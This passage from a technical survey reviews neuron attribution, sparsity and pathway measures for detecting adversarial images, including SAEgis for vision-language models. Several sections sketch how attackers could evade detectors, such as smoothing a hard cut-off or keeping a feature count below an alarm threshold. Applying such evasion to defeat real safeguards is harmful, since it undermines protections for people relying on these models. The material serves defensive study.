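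The second function is saturated, meaning that its inputs are more than enough to bring it to its maximum. A small change in a does not affect y, so the gradient is zero. Removing a does not affect y either, because b alone is enough to keep it at 1. Both measures are therefore zero for a and b, although y would be 0 if both were removed. Conductance is computed by raising a and b together from zero. The output grows with each of them until they reach 0.5 and then levels off, so each gets half the credit.

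That result depends on the baseline. If b is already 1 in the baseline, y starts at its maximum and a gets a conductance of 0. Removing a and b together would also reveal their joint effect, but a layer with 4,096 neurons has more than eight million pairs to test.

This matters for detection because classifiers often contain several neurons that respond to the same feature. An attack that silences one of them changes the activations but may barely change influence or single-neuron impact, since both were already near zero and remain so.

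### Which neurons an attack changes

Zhang and colleagues compared the neurons an attack disturbs with the neurons that produce the wrong answer. They attacked a VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, targeting each of the ten classes in turn. They then selected the 20 most sensitive neurons in the last hidden layer and the 20 that contributed most to the target class's score, measuring contribution as activation times weight. The two sets overlapped strongly for every target. In the example network, h3 is likewise both the most sensitive neuron and the main source of score B.

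In early layers, by contrast, attacks with different targets disturbed largely the same neurons, and the sets diverged only in later layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overlap to early layers detecting edges and textures that all classes share. A detector that monitors early layers might therefore recognise an attack without knowing its target, and one that monitors late layers can also use the mismatch between classes.

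They then multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor below 1. Accuracy on attacked images improved until the factor fell to about 0.85, but accuracy on clean images dropped sharply. At about 0.7, both collapsed. The classifier evidently needs these neurons, so an unusual activation in them has to be judged against a wide range of normal ones.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, lowered the sensitivity of almost all neurons in every layer that Zhang and colleagues examined. They also penalised changes in the sensitive neurons during training. Under PGD attack, the accuracy of VGG-16 was 0% with ordinary training, 46.04% with adversarial training and 48.47% with the added penalty. Activation-based detectors may therefore have smaller activation changes to detect in classifiers that already resist attacks, although Zhang and colleagues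 built no detector to test this.

On foggy images, the adversarially trained network had higher sensitivity than the ordinary one in most layers, yet the paper reports higher accuracy for it, 55.64% against 33.64%. Unless the two accuracy figures are swapped, this result conflicts with the paper's claim that lower sensitivity goes with higher accuracy.

Bluff, an interactive visualisation tool by Das and colleagues, measures connections as well as neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. To calculate the influence of a connection between two channels, it applies the connection's weights to the source channel's activations, takes the largest value in the result, then takes the median of these values over a set of images. A channel's importance is the median of its largest activation across images. Subtracting its importance on normal images from its importance on attacked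 ones shows how much the attack has excited or inhibited it.

The tool compares three groups of images: normal images of the original class, normal images of the target class, and successfully attacked images. In one example, PGD caused photographs of diamondback snakes to be classified as "vine snake". The attacked images strongly activated channels that respond to blue, including one for blue birds, although vine snakes are green. These channels were not among the most important for normal images of either class. A weaker version of the attack used more such channels than a stronger one, so a larger perturbation does not necessarily produce a more unusual pathway.

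This is encouraging for detection, but the comparison is between medians over hundreds of images. A single attacked image of a snake might activate the blue channels no more than a normal photo of a snake against the sky. Das and colleagues also chose the examples to show what the tool can do, and did not report how often attacks use channels that are not typical of either class.

### Adjusting neurons and classifying again

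Chen and colleagues found a regular pattern in how attacks change influence. They calculated gradient times activation for the 512 neurons in a late layer of a VGG-19 classifier, on 500 normal images and their attacked versions. Under several different attacks, neurons with high influence lost some of it and neurons with low influence gained some. Their method, Neuron-level Inverse Perturbation (NIP), tries to reverse this by changing the image:

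1. On normal images, rank the neurons of one layer by influence. The top five are the front neurons and the bottom five the tail neurons.
2. For each normal image, calculate which changes to the pixels would raise the activations of its front neurons and lower those of its tail neurons. Store the result.
3. For a new image, compare its remaining neurons with a template common to the normal images, and retrieve the stored change whose similarity to the template is closest.
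4. Scale that change, add it to the new image and classify the image again.

NIP corrects predictions without deciding whether an image is abnormal, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues tested it on eight image classifiers with up to 13 attacks each and 5,000 attacked images per attack. It restored the right class for about 98% of attacked images on average on AlexNet with CIFAR-10. Normal images mostly kept their labels, with accuracy rising from 91.04% to 92.51% on one classifier and falling from 98.26% to 95.51% on another. The success rate was only around 50% against attacks that bend or shift the image instead of adding a perturbation.

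Two details of the formulas do not match the explanation. First, the printed formulas add the gradient of the tail activations minus the front activations, which would strengthen the tail neurons, so the sign must be reversed to match the description. Second, the scaling factor is the image's average pixel value, which reflects brightness. Chen and colleagues say it adapts to the size of the attack, but an attack that raises some pixels and lowers others leaves the average almost unchanged.

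The results also only weakly support the idea that these particular neurons are the cause. Using only the front neurons or only the tail neurons still corrected more than 80% of the images. Using a pool of only ten stored changes for 1,000 attacked images also corrected more than 80%, even though most of the images received a change calculated from an unrelated picture.

Chen and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks to test NIP against attackers who know about it. One keeps the influence values close to those of the original image, and the other disturbs the neurons used for matching. They succeeded between 14.4% and 31.1% of the time. An attacker would need to control the final classification after the correction, but neither attack takes it into account, and each ran for only ten rounds. The success rates are therefore more likely too low than too high.

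AmI (Attacks meet Interpretability), a 2018 detector for face recognition, uses a similar adjustment to detect attacks. It relies on neurons identified beforehand as linked to features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses. For each image, AmI strengthens those neurons, weakens the others and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, it flags the image. The reasoning is that a correct identification relies on recognisable features and should survive the adjustment, while an attack relies on other neurons.

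A simplified version works on the example network. Suppose that h1 responds to a recognisable feature and h3 does not, and that the detector doubles h1 and halves h3:

| Input | Scores A and B before | Scores A and B after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 1.0, 0.2 | 1.8, 0.2 | Still A |
| Attacked A | 0.6, 1.4 | 1.0, 0.8 | Changes from B to A: alarm |
| Normal B | 0.2, 6.2 | 0.2, 3.2 | Still B |

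The method raises no false alarms, but it catches the attack only because B's lead on the attacked input is small. For an FGSM step of size ε from the normal A input, A's lead after the adjustment is 1.8 − 8ε. Any ε between 0.12 and 0.225 fools the classifier and triggers the alarm, while a larger ε keeps B ahead after the adjustment, so the attack goes undetected. An attacker who knows about the detector only needs to make the classifier more confident in the wrong class. A later re-evaluation of AmI found that attackers who take the detector into account can evade it.

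### A detector based on relevance

Nwaigwe and colleagues turned relevance into a detector that needs only one pass forwards and one back. For each input they calculate the relevance of every connection and keep the top 1%. The remaining connections form a graph, from which they take three quantities:

- The degree of each neuron, which is the number of its outgoing connections minus the number of its incoming ones.
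- The node importance of each neuron, Σⱼ 1/2^d(i, j), where d(i, j) is the shortest distance in the graph from neuron i to neuron j.
- The relevance of each connection between the last two layers, set to zero if it is not in the top 1%.

Nwaigwe and colleagues define the distance between two connected neurons as the relevance of their connection, so stronger connections count as longer. Node importance is meant to favour neurons with many close neighbours, but under this definition, if two neurons have the same number of neighbours, the one with weaker connections gets the higher importance.

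They classify each quantity with logistic regression, a standard method that learns a weight for every entry and combines them into a probability of attack. For the degrees they also use a test based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. Between a single value and a sample, it is simply the average absolute difference. The test statistic is

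WSR = Σⱼ W(zⱼ, Bⱼ) / Σⱼ W(zⱼ, Aⱼ),

where zⱼ is the degree of neuron j on the new input. Bⱼ contains that neuron's degrees on normal inputs of the predicted class, and Aⱼ its degrees on attacked inputs that the classifier wrongly assigned to that class. If a neuron has a degree of 3 on the new input, normal degrees of 2, 3 and 4, and attacked degrees of −1, 0 and 1, the two distances are 0.67 and 3. The ratio is 0.22, which suggests a normal input. A ratio above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

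The sums include only neurons whose average degree is higher on normal inputs than on attacked ones. The first variant of the test requires this for every class, and the second chooses a separate set of neurons for each class. On VGG-19 with CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Detection rate, regression on degrees | False positive rate | AUC, second Wasserstein variant |
|---|---|---|---|
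| FGSM | 99.86% | 0% | 0.999 |
| PGD | 99.73% | 0.08% | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.84% | 1.000 |
| Square | 98.21% | 1.02% | 0.997 |
| DeepFool | 99.08% | 2.45% | 0.993 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.20% | 0.23% | 0.974 |

DeepFool, like Carlini–Wagner, searches for a small change that is just enough to alter the prediction. For Carlini–Wagner, the regression classified almost every input as normal and missed nearly 96% of the attacks. The Wasserstein test separated the two groups well using the same degrees, so the degrees contained information that the regression did not use. The first variant of the test reached only 0.748. Only 34 neurons met its condition for Carlini–Wagner, compared with 776 for PGD, which suggests that the smaller perturbation leaves fewer consistent traces.

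Results varied more on other classifiers. On a small network for handwritten digits, both variants of the test scored about 0.4 against Carlini–Wagner, worse than chance. On another classifier, the relevances in the last layers were all too small to reach the top 1%, so the third quantity was always zero and detected nothing. Nwaigwe and colleagues write that both variants outperform Random Subspace Analysis, an existing detector that compares compressed activations with class averages, but their figures include exceptions. On InceptionResNetV2 with CIFAR-10, for example, Random Subspace Analysis scored 0.986 against DeepFool, while the better variant scored 0.885.

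These results are strong for such a compact summary, particularly since it covered only the last few layers of the three large classifiers. However, the detector had the advantage of training on the same attacks it was tested on. The set of neurons in the test also differs from attack to attack, and a deployed detector would not know which set to use. FGSM could also change pixels by up to 10% of their range, and PGD by up to 5%, both well above the roughly one brightness step in the panda example.

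Nwaigwe and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would be very difficult because keeping only the top 1% of connections is a hard cut-off, which gradients cannot pass through, but they did not test one. An attacker could replace the cut-off with a smooth approximation, or search without gradients as the Square attack does. Zhang and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, note that most defences at the time gave a false sense of safety and failed against attacks that worked around blocked gradients.

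### Removing the most influential neurons

An influence measure is more credible if removing the neurons it selects actually changes the prediction. Wang, Liu and colleagues carried out this check on vision transformers. These classifiers cut an image into patches and process them through a stack of similar layers, each of which contains a block of ordinary neurons. A neuron path consists of one neuron from each block, and its joint attribution score is

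JAS = (Σₙ aₙ) · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(t·a₁, …, t·a_N)/∂aₗ dt,

where a₁ to a_N are the activations of the chosen neurons and F is the probability of the image's labelled class. The integral increases all the chosen activations together from zero to their actual values. Testing every possible path is impossible, so the search begins with the first layer and adds, in each layer, the neuron that gives the highest score with those already chosen.

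The score is useful for ranking paths but does not measure a share of the output, because it multiplies each neuron's gradient by the activations of all the neurons, not just its own. For F = a + 2b with a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 7 but the score is (1 + 3) · (1 + 2) = 12. The average score on one of the transformers was 1.0086, which is larger than any possible change in a probability.

Wang, Liu and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero for each image and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed on ImageNet. They compared their own paths with the most active neuron in each layer, and with paths from an earlier gradient method called influence patterns:

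| Neurons removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active | +0.07% | −0.15% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Influence patterns | −0.50% | −1.24% | −1.41% | −15.67% |
| Joint attribution score | −2.40% | −3.81% | −5.28% | −26.50% |

Removing the most active neurons made almost no difference in three of the four classifiers. High activation is therefore a poor guide to impact, and a detector that monitors only the most active neurons may miss neurons with more impact. The neurons selected by the joint score had more impact in every case, although removing them left the prediction unchanged for most images.

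ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16 both have 12 layers and nearly the same structure, and differ mainly in their initial training. But MAE-B-16 lost eleven times as much accuracy as ViT-B-16 when one neuron was removed from each layer. A threshold on neuron impact that works for one classifier is therefore unlikely to work for another, even one with a similar structure.

Doubling the chosen activations instead of removing them raised accuracy by 2.04% to 7.28%. The neurons were selected using the correct label, since F is the probability of the labelled class, which makes the gain less surprising. A detector would have to use the predicted class instead, and on an attacked image it would select the neurons that support the wrong prediction.

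The paths also varied by class. Images of the same class tended to share certain neurons in most layers, and classes with similar meanings had similar patterns of neuron use. This fits the earlier result for critical data routing paths, where an attack that changed the prediction from "tabby" to "tiger cat" left few traces. If similar classes use similar neurons, mistaking one for the other requires only a small change of path.

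### Strong paths that cancel out

All these measures give one number per neuron, per connection or per chosen set. A neuron usually affects the output through many routes, some of which raise a class score while others lower it. Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, measures each route separately. For a path through neurons with activations a₀, a₁, …, a_L, from an input value to the output, the contribution is

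C = ∫₀¹ (∂a_L/∂a_{L−1}) · … · (∂a₁/∂a₀) · (∂a₀/∂t) dt.

The formula multiplies the gradients along the path, including the rate at which the input value moves away from the baseline, and integrates the product from the baseline to the actual input. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the same quantity appeared in 2020 as "influence paths". They add a summation property that holds at every level. The contributions of all paths through a neuron sum to its conductance, and those of all paths in the network sum to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

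For score A in the example network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the four paths contribute:

| Path | Normal A | Attacked A |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → A | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| x2 → h1 → A | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| x1 → h2 → A | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| x2 → h2 → A | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The attack halves the contribution of h1, from 0.8 to 0.4, by changing the balance between the two paths through it. The combined size of the two paths, ignoring their signs, is 1.2 on both inputs.

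Liu, Ganguli and colleagues found much more extreme cases in a network trained on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One neuron in the first layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. Many of the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones cancelled almost exactly. Ignoring sign, the paths' combined strength was similar to that in cases where the same neuron had a large effect on another digit's score.

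The researchers chose this neuron partly because its contribution did not closely follow its activation, so they also examined all 128 neurons in the layer for every combination of digit and score. They divided the combined size of the contributions by the size of the net result, a ratio that equals 1 when nothing cancels. The ratio was roughly three times as high when they separated the contributions by full path as when they separated them only by the neuron's connections to the next layer. The distribution of ratios was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starting points.

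Path contribution does not always match the effect of removal. For y = a + b − ab at a = 1 and b = 2, removing a raises the output from 1 to 2, so the impact of a is −1. The direct path from a contributes 1 and its path through the product contributes −1, so its total contribution is 0. The results differ because removal attributes the whole product to a, and would do the same for b, whereas path contribution splits the product between them. The two approaches agreed better in the digit network, where the contributions of the selected neuron's 100 strongest paths closely followed the effect of replacing each path's signal with its baseline value.

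For a detector, a near-zero value for a neuron is ambiguous. The neuron may have little to do with the prediction, or it may have strong positive and negative effects that cancel out. An attack could reroute the signal through a neuron without changing the net value, and a detector that uses one number per neuron would miss it. Cancellation can also make an attack easier to detect, because a slight disturbance of two large opposing totals produces a large relative change in their difference.

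Liu, Ganguli and colleagues studied ordinary inputs and did not test attacks or detection, so it is unknown which effect is more common. Recording paths for every input would also be slow. A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths. The researchers' search algorithm avoids examining them all, but it still took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the strongest 100,000.

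## Activation sparsity

Influence and impact give a value for every neuron. Activation sparsity is one number for a whole layer, and calculating it takes a single run of the classifier and no gradients. For a layer of n neurons with activations a₁ to aₙ on input x, it is

s(x) = |{i : aᵢ = 0}| / n,

the share of neurons that are inactive. In the example network, one of the three hidden neurons is inactive on each normal input, so s = 1/3. On the attacked input all three are active, so s = 0. A detector that flagged every sparsity below 1/3 would separate these three inputs perfectly.

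The definition assumes that an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, as it does with ReLU. *DAVIS* (2026) attributes the poor performance of several out-of-distribution detectors on networks with SiLU, GELU or tanh to the dense activations these functions produce. In such networks, a sparsity measure has to count activations below a small threshold instead of exact zeros, so the result depends on the threshold.

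### Other quantities called sparsity

Networks can also have sparse weights, meaning that many connections have a weight of zero. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, call this static sparsity, because it is the same for every input, and call activation sparsity dynamic. Path density is the share of the network's connections that belong to an input's pathway. Concentration is the extent to which a few neurons account for most of a layer's activation. One way to measure it is the largest activation's share of the layer's total. The example network shows how these quantities differ:

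| Measure | Normal A | Attacked A | Normal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Share of weights that are zero | 3/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| Density of the effective path (θ = 0.5) | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Largest activation's share of the total | 80% | 50% | 94% |

Path density stays the same under attack because the effective path moves from one pair of connections to another. Sparsity and concentration both fall, but one can change without the other. For example, if the normal A activations changed from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, concentration would fall and sparsity would stay the same.

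Some papers use "sparsity" in other senses. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) uses a sparsity parameter to control which neurons the detector monitors. The defence in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) replaces values close to a channel's average with that average, which does not make the neurons inactive.

### Equal sparsity with different pathways

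Sparsity depends on how many neurons are active and not on which ones. A layer of 512 neurons can be exactly half active in more than 10¹⁵² ways, all with the same sparsity. The consequences for detection appear in the example network when the size of the FGSM step from the normal A input varies:

| ε | (x1, x2) | Active neurons | Sparsity | Scores A and B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
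| 0 | (1.0, 0.2) | h1, h2 | 1/3 | 1.0, 0.2 | A |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.3) | h1, h2, h3 | 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | A |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | h1, h2, h3 | 0 | 0.6, 1.4 | B |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6) | h2, h3 | 1/3 | 0.2, 3.0 | B |

The inputs in the first and last rows have the same sparsity, but their effective paths, x1 → h1 → A and x2 → h3 → B, share no connection. With a step of 0.4, h1 is inactive and h3 is active, so the sparsity returns to its normal value. The detector that worked on the original three inputs would miss this larger attack, and it would flag the input with ε = 0.1, which the classifier still classifies correctly.

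### How attacks spread activation across channels

The main evidence on active and inactive channels under attack comes from Bai, Zeng and colleagues' *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021). They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with PGD, and averaged the activations of each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer across spatial positions. The attacked images generally produced higher average activations than the normal ones.

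Bai and colleagues then counted how often each channel was active for images of a single class, treating a channel as active if its value exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the largest value among the 512 channels. Normal images activated some channels often and others rarely, while attacked images activated the channels more evenly. Attacked images frequently activated channels that were rarely active for normal images of the class, and they inhibited some that were most often active. The same pattern appeared in the other CIFAR-10 classes, and a similar one appeared in a 152-layer classifier tested on 5,900 dog photographs from ImageNet.

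These frequencies describe channels over many images, but a detector needs a property of a single image. Suppose a layer has two channels and every normal image activates only the first. If half the attacked images activate only the first and half only the second, attacked images use both channels equally often, yet every image still has a sparsity of 1/2. Since attacks both activate and inhibit channels, they could decrease a single image's sparsity, increase it or leave it unchanged. Bai and colleagues did not report which of these happened.

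Counting active neurons may reveal little about whether an image has been attacked. The k-winners-take-all defence limits how many neurons can be active by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. In one comparison it kept 20%, but attacked images still activated many of the channels that normal images rarely used. The classifier's accuracy was 50.72% under an ordinary PGD attack and 16.72% under a stronger version.

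After adversarial training, channels activated at more similar frequencies on normal and attacked images, although attacked images still activated some of the rarely used channels. *CIFS* (2021), which used the same 1% threshold, reports that adversarial training also changes which channels respond to attacked images, strengthening those that support the correct prediction and weakening those that count against it.

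Bai and colleagues also trained networks to suppress the channels that contribute little to the predicted class. Adding this to standard adversarial training raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.58% to 47.40%. The small gain suggests that activations in these channels are at most a minor reason attacks succeed.

### Lowering sparsity without changing the prediction

Krithivasan and colleagues attacked sparsity directly. Some hardware saves time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that activates more neurons makes the classifier slower and drains a device's battery. Their attack searches for a small change to the image that minimises

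−(1/k)·Σᵢ tanh(β·aᵢ) + c·L(x, y),

where k is the number of neurons, y is the class that the network originally predicted, and L grows as the network moves away from that prediction. The first term is a smooth count of the active neurons. With β = 20, an activation of 0 adds nothing to the sum and one of 0.1 already adds 0.96. An exact count would jump from 0 to 1 and give the search no gradient to follow.

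They tested the attack on four image classifiers, in which between 48% and 74% of activations were zero on clean images. The attack reduced average sparsity by a factor of 1.16 to 1.52 when the perturbation was limited, and by a factor of 1.55 to 1.82 when it was not. The average factor with the limit was 1.25, which would reduce a sparsity of 60% to 48%. The lowest sparsity among attacked images was lower than the lowest among clean images by a factor of 1.58 to 1.78. The classifiers' accuracy did not fall.

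The attack works because many neurons have sums just below zero. It raises these sums slightly above zero, so the neurons become active but contribute too little to change the prediction. On the classifier for handwritten digits, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.83 with no loss of accuracy when c was 0.3. When c was 0, the attack ignored the prediction and accuracy fell by 70%, but sparsity fell by almost the same factor, 1.85, so a sparsity detector could hardly distinguish the two versions.

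An attack can also change a classifier's predictions with little effect on sparsity. Krithivasan and colleagues made images to lower sparsity in one CIFAR-10 classifier and gave them to three others that the attack had not used. Sparsity fell nearly as much in those three, but accuracy fell too, by almost 60%. Their full black-box attack therefore applied an existing targeted attack to the misclassified images to restore the original class. This second attack changed the predictions but altered sparsity by no more than 2%. Its starting images already had unusually low sparsity, so an attack on clean images may alter sparsity more.

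For one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, sparsity varied by only about 6% across 500 clean images, so a detector would probably flag many of these attacks. Such an alarm is useful if the aim is to protect a battery, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to find misclassified inputs. Krithivasan and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardware's delay or energy use, which indirectly measures sparsity on such hardware.

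### Sparsity as a detection feature

No published experiment appears to have tested activation sparsity as the only feature of a detector. The closest is by Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that the last hidden layer was sparser on normal images than on out-of-distribution ones, and combined the number of active neurons with their total activation:

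NAN(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ / |{i : aᵢ > 0}|.

With ReLU, the negative-aware norm (NAN) is the average activation of the active neurons, and a low value suggests an abnormal input. In the example network, NAN is 0.5 for the normal A input, 1.6 for the normal B input and 0.4 for the attacked input. Total activation alone would wrongly make the attacked input look more normal than the A input, because its total is 1.2 and A's is 1.0.

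Park and colleagues measured the benefit of the sparsity term by removing it:

| Normal data | Score | AUC | Abnormal images missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Total activation | 0.580 | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | NAN | 0.923 | 31.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total activation | 0.924 | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | NAN | 0.949 | 30.1% |

On ImageNet, total activation alone did little better than chance, so the count of active neurons was essential to the result. The count might not work alone either, because a ratio can separate two groups even when neither its numerator nor its denominator does. The gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, and none of the tests used adversarial examples.

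Other detectors use information about sparsity without isolating how much it contributes to detection. NeuroTrace includes a sparsity ratio in the features of each node in its graphs. *DLA* (2019) trains a second network on the activity patterns of fully connected layers, and the detector in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* uses the activations of selected neurons. A classifier trained on such patterns can learn to use the number of inactive neurons, but its detection rate does not show whether it does.

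The size of activations can also help detect anomalous inputs when the number of active neurons does not. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024), a normal image is more likely than an out-of-distribution one to produce a strong response in a few neurons of a channel. This pattern disappears when the network averages the channel. *ReAct* (2021) caps the averaged values at a level such as the 90th percentile for normal data, to limit abnormal activations while preserving most normal ones. The cap doesn't change the number of active neurons, so any improvement in detection comes from the size of their activations.

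### Counting features associated with attacks

A count of active neurons or features is more informative if it includes only those that attacks tend to activate. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, uses such a count to detect attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text.

The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a large set. This one has 32,768 features and keeps 64 active for each image token, the model's representation of a small part of the image. Its sparsity is therefore about 99.8% on every input, so an attack can change which features are active but not how many.

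To select the features, the researchers ran the model on 800 clean and 100 attacked images. For each feature and image they calculated

score = (strongest activation) · log(1 + number of tokens where the feature is active).

They kept the 256 features whose average score rose most from clean to attacked images. For a new image with a set of tokens T, the detector then calculates

N(x) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ,ₜ > 0),

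where aᵢ,ₜ is the activation of selected feature i at token t, and the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. N(x) is thus the average number of attack-associated features per token. If an image had four tokens with 1, 0, 2 and 5 of these features active, N would be 2. The alarm threshold is the 98th percentile of N on 100 other clean images, so only the selection of features requires attacked ones.

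The researchers tested three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which develop a perturbation on other models and transfer it to the target. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so the published precision and detection rates imply the number of false alarms. The table compares a detector on one layer with one that averages N over three layers:

| Features selected on | Tested on | One layer: detected / false alarms | Three layers: detected / false alarms |
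|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 photographs, FOA-Attack | Same | 95 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
| Medical images, FOA-Attack | Same | 84 / 2 | 92 / 5 |
| LLaVA photographs, SSA-CWA | Medical images, same attack | 92 / 41 | 97 / 13 |
| Medical images, FOA-Attack | NIPS17 photographs, same attack | 98 / 5 | 100 / 22 |
| NIPS17 photographs, SSA-CWA | Same photographs, M-Attack | 35 / 3 | 99 / 0 |
| Medical images, SSA-CWA | Same images, FOA-Attack | 28 / 1 | 91 / 2 |

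The three-layer detector still recognised attacks that were not used to choose its features, largely because different attacks activated many of the same features in an early layer. They shared fewer features in deeper layers. The threshold should produce about two false alarms per 100 clean images, but the detector produced 22 when its features and threshold came from medical images and the test images were photographs. Unfamiliar kinds of clean images can also activate the selected features, so anyone deploying the detector would need to set the threshold using images like those it will receive.

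The autoencoder reconstructed clean and attacked images with almost the same error. The useful difference was in which features were active. For out-of-distribution images, how strongly the features activate may matter more. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that such images activate the main features of the class they are mistaken for, but more weakly than genuine members of that class do. A count that treats weak and strong activations alike could miss this difference.

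The SAEgis experiments did not include an adaptive attack. An attacker with access to the model and the autoencoder could use a smooth count like that of Krithivasan and colleagues to search for an image that misleads the model but keeps N below the threshold.

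## Comparing an input's pathway with the pathways of its predicted class

The effective path records which neurons carried a prediction, rather than how many were active. To judge whether an input is abnormal, a detector must compare the input's path with paths that are normal for the predicted class. Qiu and colleagues merge the effective paths of many training images into a class path, then measure how much of a new image's path lies inside it.

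### Building a class path

The class path of a class c is the union of the effective paths of its correctly classified training images x₁ to xₘ:

P_c = P(x₁) ∪ P(x₂) ∪ … ∪ P(xₘ).

A connection belongs to the class path if it is in the effective path of at least one of these images. This union is simple to take because an effective path only records whether each connection is included. Qiu and colleagues point out that the gates in critical data routing paths cannot be merged this way, since they are not just on or off.

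Merging discards how often the images used each connection, so a connection that one odd training image used counts as much as one that every image used. The union also never shrinks, so each additional training image can only make it easier for an attacked image to fit. In practice, the growth slows. Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) found that class paths began to level off after about 100 images in *Ptolemy*, a hardware design for the same kind of detector.

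In the example network, the class path of A is x1 → h1 → A and the class path of B is x2 → h3 → B. With input values between 0 and 1 and θ = 0.5, every input the network assigns to a class takes that class's path, so more training data would not change either path.

These two class paths share no connections, but in real networks class paths overlap. Qiu and colleagues measure the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of connections in both paths divided by the number in at least one of them. In LeNet, a small classifier for handwritten digits, the coefficient ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 across pairs of digits and averaged 0.46. They round this to 0.5 and conclude that two classes share about half their paths, but the coefficient understates the fraction of each path that is shared. If two paths have 150 connections each and share 100, the coefficient is 100/200 = 0.5, although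 each path shares two-thirds of its connections with the other.

The overlap appears to follow visual similarity. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average coefficient of 0.35, and 5 and 8 overlapped the most. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, Qiu and colleagues found more overlap between two kinds of flower than between a flower and a vehicle. Overlap makes some attacks harder to detect. If an attack changes a 5 into an 8, for example, much of the original path may already lie inside the class path of 8.

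### Similarity for the top class and the runner-up

The path similarity of an image to its predicted class p is

J = |S ∩ S_p| / |S|,

where S is the set of connections in the image's path and S_p is the set in the class path. If an image's path has 200 connections and 190 of them are in the class path, J is 0.95. Qiu and colleagues do not use the Jaccard coefficient here because a class path is so much larger than one image's path that the result would be close to zero for every image.

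On LeNet, J was almost always 1 for normal test images, which had not been used to build the class paths, and below 1 for most attacked images. For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculate J separately for each layer. They also calculate it for the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, by tracing a second effective path back from the runner-up and comparing it with the runner-up's class path. Similarity to the predicted class is called rank-1 similarity, and similarity to the runner-up is called rank-2 similarity.

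The example network shows why the runner-up is useful:

| Input | Path from predicted class | Path from runner-up | Rank-1 similarity | Rank-2 similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | x1 → h1 → A | x1 → h2 → B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked A | x2 → h3 → B | x1 → h1 → A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal B | x2 → h3 → B | x2 → h2 → A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rank-1 similarity is 1 for all three inputs, so it cannot detect the attack. For the attacked input, the runner-up class is A, and h1 still supplies 0.4 of A's score of 0.6, so the runner-up path is the same as A's class path. For the normal B input, the runner-up is also A, but its score of 0.2 comes entirely from h2, which is not in A's class path. Subtracting rank-2 from rank-1 similarity separates the attacked input from both normal ones.

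The same thing happens in large classifiers because most attacks make only small changes to the image. An untargeted attack only needs to raise one wrong class's score above the right one's, and much of the evidence for the right class survives. Qiu and colleagues found that the runner-up for an attacked image was often the class the network had predicted before the attack. The runner-up for a normal image is just the next-best match, and its score may come from connections that genuine members of that class rarely use.

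A stronger attack can remove this trace. In the example network, when an FGSM step of ε up to 0.3 from the normal A input changes the prediction, the runner-up path still goes through h1. Beyond 0.3, h2 contributes more to A's score than h1 does, the rank-2 similarity drops to 0, and the attacked input looks like a normal B. *AdvScan* (2026), a study of detecting attacks from a chip's power consumption, provides some evidence of such suppression in a real digit classifier. It reports that attacks that made the classifier read a 0 as a 6 suppressed the neuron for 0 and strongly activated the one for 6. The neuron for 0 could still have ranked second.

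Ambiguous normal inputs can also match the pathway of a second class. A genuine member of B at (0.7, 0.4) has scores of 0.4 and 1.3, and its runner-up path is x1 → h1 → A. Its rank-2 similarity is 1, so the detector would raise a false alarm.

On AlexNet, attacked images had, on average, lower rank-1 similarity and higher rank-2 similarity than normal images. Different attacks produced almost the same pattern across layers. Rank-1 similarity fell most where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones. On ResNet-50, the largest changes were in the last several layers.

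### Combining the layers into a detector

To combine these values into one score, Qiu and colleagues use a weighted sum that they call joint similarity:

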